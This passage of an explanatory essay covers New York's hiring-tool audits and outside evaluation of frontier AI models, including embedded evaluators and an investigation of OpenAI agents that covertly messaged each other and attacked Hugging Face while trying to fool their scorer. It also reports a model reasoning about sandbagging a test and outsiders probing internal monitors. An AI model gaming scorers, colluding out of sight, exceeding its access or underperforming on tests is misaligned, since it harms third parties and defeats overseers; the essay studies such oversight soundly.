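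Sources disagree about whether the agency could do more under the present law. Wright and colleagues hold that it has no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller, in Timko and Schmidt's account, found that it may do so but rarely does. At a minimum, the law's text does not require a complaint to bring a case, and anyone can read an audit that is already online.

In its November alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement across the agency's work under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. This forecast is about the agency as a whole, so it isn't evidence of penalties under Local Law 144. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also addresses such tools, but it only orders a study of how they affect employees. Illinois has gone further by barring employers, since January 2026,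 from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A discriminatory result there can therefore itself be a violation.

### The case for a narrow, public number

The impact ratio's simplicity is also its main advantage. Every auditor has to use the same formula, and the published summary must include the number of applicants and the selection rates, so readers can recalculate the ratio themselves. An audit that also covered validity, age and disability would be more informative, but it would depend much more on the auditor's judgement, and such audits would be harder to compare.

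Outsiders have already done some of the checking because the audits are published. Gerchick and colleagues combined the 116 audits into a public dataset for comparing tools, auditors and years. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems partly because the companies had put their audits online. The drivers who challenged Uber had nothing comparable and had to go to court to find out how the company had reviewed their cases.

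Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think its main benefit may be inside companies, where it makes employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because nobody publishes impact ratios for the recruiters who took over from the tools.

This defence is convincing for the audits that employers publish, although pooled records and missing data make them less comparable than they look. It does not help with the audits that employers withhold. The city could cheaply make audits easier to find and compare by keeping them all in one public register. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, and found that some employers had replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which prevented the year-to-year comparison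 that yearly audits should allow.

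## Outside evaluators of frontier AI models

Evaluators of frontier AI models, the most capable models at any given time, have no set formula like the ratio that New York's hiring law requires auditors to calculate. They have to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and whether its developer would notice in time, and they depend on the developer for most of their information.

People in this field use "audit" for four different jobs: testing a model before release, checking a developer's written claims about safety, investigating an incident, and working inside the company for weeks or months as an embedded evaluator. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has done all four.

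### What each job can still change

| Job | When it happens | What the findings can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Shortly before the public gets the model | Whether and how the developer releases it |
| Checking safety claims | After the developer has written its argument, often with the model already in use | The argument, and decisions about later models |
| Investigating an incident | After the harm | Safeguards against the next incident |
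| Embedded evaluation | During training and internal use | Decisions about a model that is still changing |

Evaluators in these jobs normally can't stop anything. A developer that gets a worrying result can delay the release or go ahead, and the evaluator's main recourse is to tell the public. An embedded evaluator may read a training run's records while the run continues, but she still has to persuade somebody at the company to halt it. By Baum and Laux's test, she isn't on the loop, however quickly she notices a problem.

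Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models. METR published summaries of such tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at this stage is too late, because a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so a test of the final version could not have prevented the attack. Apollo, a research organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, has an interest in the paper's conclusion because it sells this kind of expertise, but the Hugging Face attack supports that conclusion.

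Outsiders check safety claims by reading a document in which the developer argues that a risk is low and assessing whether the evidence supports that argument. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that readers could not check because they rested on unpublished evidence.

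Outside reviews can improve a developer's argument. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems that automate research. It published two versions of the review, the second to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. But the review is dated 8 May, about three months after the report, so if METR had found a serious flaw, Anthropic would have been relying on the flawed argument for those months.

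### Queries, internals and documents

How much an evaluator can find depends on what she can examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) describes the main kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model queries and read its answers. White-box access also lets her inspect the model's weights, follow its internal computations and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers material such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

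Suppose a model behaves well unless a prompt contains a particular phrase. An evaluator with black-box access would have to guess the phrase. If she could search the training data, she might find the examples that taught the model to react to it. If she could interview the engineers, they might tell her that someone had already noticed the odd behaviour.

In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute proposed an auditing scale that combines access with time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, each meant to give auditors more confidence in their conclusions than the level below. At level 1, "limited assurance", an auditor typically spends a few weeks on one system, queries several versions of it and sees a small amount of unpublished information. Level 2, "moderate assurance", takes at least months and covers the company's practices as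 well as its models. The auditor sees part of the models' internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, and its unredacted safety arguments. She can also interview staff in several departments and remove the model's safeguards to test how it behaves.

The scale is useful because a company could use the phrase "independent audit" for three weeks of queries or for six months in its offices. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is similarly vague, since it expects "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. The levels describe what auditors can examine, but they don't measure how often auditors find the faults that are there. To measure that, somebody would have to plant a fault in a model and count how many auditors find it. eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics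 Test* mentions research Anthropic published in March 2025 on auditing language models for hidden objectives. An assurance level would be more informative if readers knew how often its auditors find planted faults.

### What outsiders established about the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outsiders from nonprofits investigate. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

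They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had discovered a way to exchange messages. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack grew out of a search for ways to fool the automated program that scored the agents' work, because many of them had received tasks that happened to be impossible. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

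An evaluator who could only query the models would have been unlikely to discover this. Wijk and colleagues relied on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, and traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway, which suggests that clearer instructions alone would not have stopped them.

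The day before METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms, METR published its views on what such an investigation requires. The Decoder summarises the list, so readers can compare what METR wanted with what the three investigators got.

| What METR says an investigation needs | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that played the largest part |
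| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated the internal model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from repeating the situation with a small change to see whether the model would attack again.

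The investigators also had to rely on OpenAI to collect the data. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler rule that included any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A company that had left out a large group of agents would probably have failed this check, but it can't detect messages that agents deleted before OpenAI copied the board. The investigators thought such deletions unlikely but could not exclude them.

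The amount of text was the hardest problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes). If 1,300 transcripts averaged only two million tokens each, they would contain 2.6 billion tokens. A person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years, to read them all.

The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but say they are not confident that they would have. Investigators who need help from a model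 they are investigating should at least use a second model from another developer to check some of the results.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) uses these limits to argue that the investigation was incomplete. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The criticism is fair with respect to scope. The investigators and OpenAI had agreed not to cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. These questions bear most on whether it will happen again. However, on the narrower question of what the agents did and why, the report gives far more evidence than OpenAI's word alone, and it describes its own weaknesses in more detail than its critics do.

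Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their main conclusions. This pressure is relevant to every arrangement of this kind, and a ban on fees would not have removed it, since they took no payment from OpenAI.

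### When a model recognises a test

An evaluator wants to learn how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, but a model may act differently if it can tell it is being tested. In March 2025, Apollo Research gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a biology test along with information that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. According to eWeek, the model's written reasoning mentioned that this might be a test in 33% of runs in one version of the setup. In one case, it reasoned that it should avoid showing too much knowledge, gave several wrong answers, and then decided that the real test was probably about honesty and that it should answer correctly. Models that did not write out their reasoning mentioned a test in 1% of runs or fewer, but this may have been only because they had nowhere to mention it.

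The effect on an evaluation depends on how often the model recognises one. Suppose a model would misbehave in a share p of real cases, recognises a share r of tests, and always behaves well when it does. The evaluator will then measure

observed rate = p × (1 − r).

If p is 1% and the model recognises a third of the tests, she can expect about seven violations in 1,000 tests and will almost certainly see at least one. If it recognises 95% of them, the expected number falls to 0.5, and there is about a 60% chance that she sees none. The model is equally dangerous in both cases. Running more tests of the same kind would help only slowly, and not at all if the model recognised every test.

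Records of ordinary use inside the company are better evidence here, because a model doing real work has less reason to suspect a test. This is a strong reason to embed evaluators, who can read such records. But in the Hugging Face attack, the agents behaved worse because they knew that a program would score them. A model that recognises a test may try to please or deceive the scorer, so an evaluator can't assume that tests always make models look safer than they are.

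### The embedded evaluators of late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, the two companies had carried out different parts of this commitment.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, also has access similar to an employee's.

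OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. It will look at training, evaluations and internal use, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. The table combines the OpenAI and Apollo Research announcements with Anthropic's.

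| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
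| Staff | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague | Approved employees; OpenAI must know before a substantive talk with anyone else | Approved researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto it but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
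| If they disagree | METR can say in public whether a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain in public how the limits affected its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee, and report which requests OpenAI refused |

OpenAI also plans two assessments with METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the first, in which METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour, including failures the company's monitors missed. METR can choose what to look for within that run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the computations inside models and will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems during training.

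Altman promised "employee-like access", but OpenAI's pilots fall short of it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

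The missing messages could matter a good deal, because an outsider who could read the staff's conversations might have connected the early signs of the Hugging Face attack. An outsider who has to request specific documents must already suspect a problem to know what to ask for.

The most serious restriction on Transluce is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. The model that played the largest part in the Hugging Face attack was an internal-only OpenAI model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model, it could not tell the public. It would have to give the finding to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report. The committee is better placed than Transluce to make the company act, but outsiders would have to trust the committee.

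The limits on how Apollo can use conversations with OpenAI employees are easier to defend. Apollo can publish what they tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which guards against rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Employees may still hesitate to share awkward information, because OpenAI has to know about the conversation in advance.

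Anthropic's terms are clearly stronger, though they are partly the result of negotiation. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 5 November, METR published its review of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. NPR reports that the review caused concern in the field and led to calls for regulation. A developer that could veto publication might have preferred to delay such a review.

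### Secrets, security and cost

Developers have real reasons to limit evaluators' access. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious people, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power it uses and how it trains its models (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Evaluators may need the same information to judge a risk. For instance, an evaluator has to know how a model was trained to find out whether the training rewarded deception.

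Outside evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. The key was for publicly available models, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that held the weights of an unreleased model would be a more attractive target. Both developers have reduced this risk by having evaluators work on site with company equipment. Security is then a weaker reason to withhold documents from evaluators, because the documents never leave the building, but it is still a good reason to screen the people who come in, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff.

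The right to redact is a reasonable compromise if the evaluator can say how the redactions affected her conclusions. Under its terms with Anthropic, METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text, so readers can learn that a dispute exists but not who is right. A neutral third party with access to the unredacted text could settle such disputes. The closest example is the board committee that receives Transluce's report, but it belongs to the foundation whose company is being examined.

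*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, one of its principles from September. This is clearly right for some findings. METR employees spent three weeks at Anthropic in the spring, and three weeks at OpenAI in the autumn with a colleague from Redwood Research, attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside each company. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which shows that outsiders can find faults a developer has missed. Publishing the details before a repair would help anyone who wanted to evade the monitors. But the delay should have a fixed end, since a developer could otherwise postpone bad news by repairing the fault slowly.

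Cost also limits outside evaluators, though less than secrecy does. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, which OpenAI gave them free. OpenAI also raised the speed at which they could process text tenfold over the three visits, and without this they could have analysed much less. The staff who answered their questions were also busy with the incident. $400,000 is a modest sum for OpenAI but a large one for a nonprofit, so the developer controls how thorough the evaluation can be even when it pays no fee.

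### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic lists four things an outside evaluator needs: expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access, and the freedom to publish. Independence and access are in tension as long as developers grant access at their discretion. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to refuse developers' money. But it still needs their permission to do this kind of work, and both companies decide whom to admit.

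Some evaluators are closer than others to the company they evaluate. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire's published findings deserve less weight as independent evidence than Apollo's or METR's.

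Anthropic compares its scheme with bank supervision, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The work is similar, but a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't ask them to leave after a critical report. The examiners also report to an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR reports to the public and relies on others to act.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, so it goes only a little way towards making outside assessment an obligation. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed it, and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A signatory that chose a friendly auditor,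 or gave a good one only six days to work, would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

State legislators have considered firmer arrangements. Under a 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state would have designated private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That would give developers a reason to grant evaluators access, but it could also lead them to look for the most lenient certifier unless the state removed certifiers whose clients kept causing harm. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency that takes reports of their misconduct. Enrolment would help deal with dishonest auditors but wouldn't give auditors access to the records they need.

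A court can order a company to produce records, which no invited evaluator can do. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers may be able to demand the internal messages that the assessors can't read. The lawyers would receive those messages months after the events, and would probably need experts like METR's staff to explain them.
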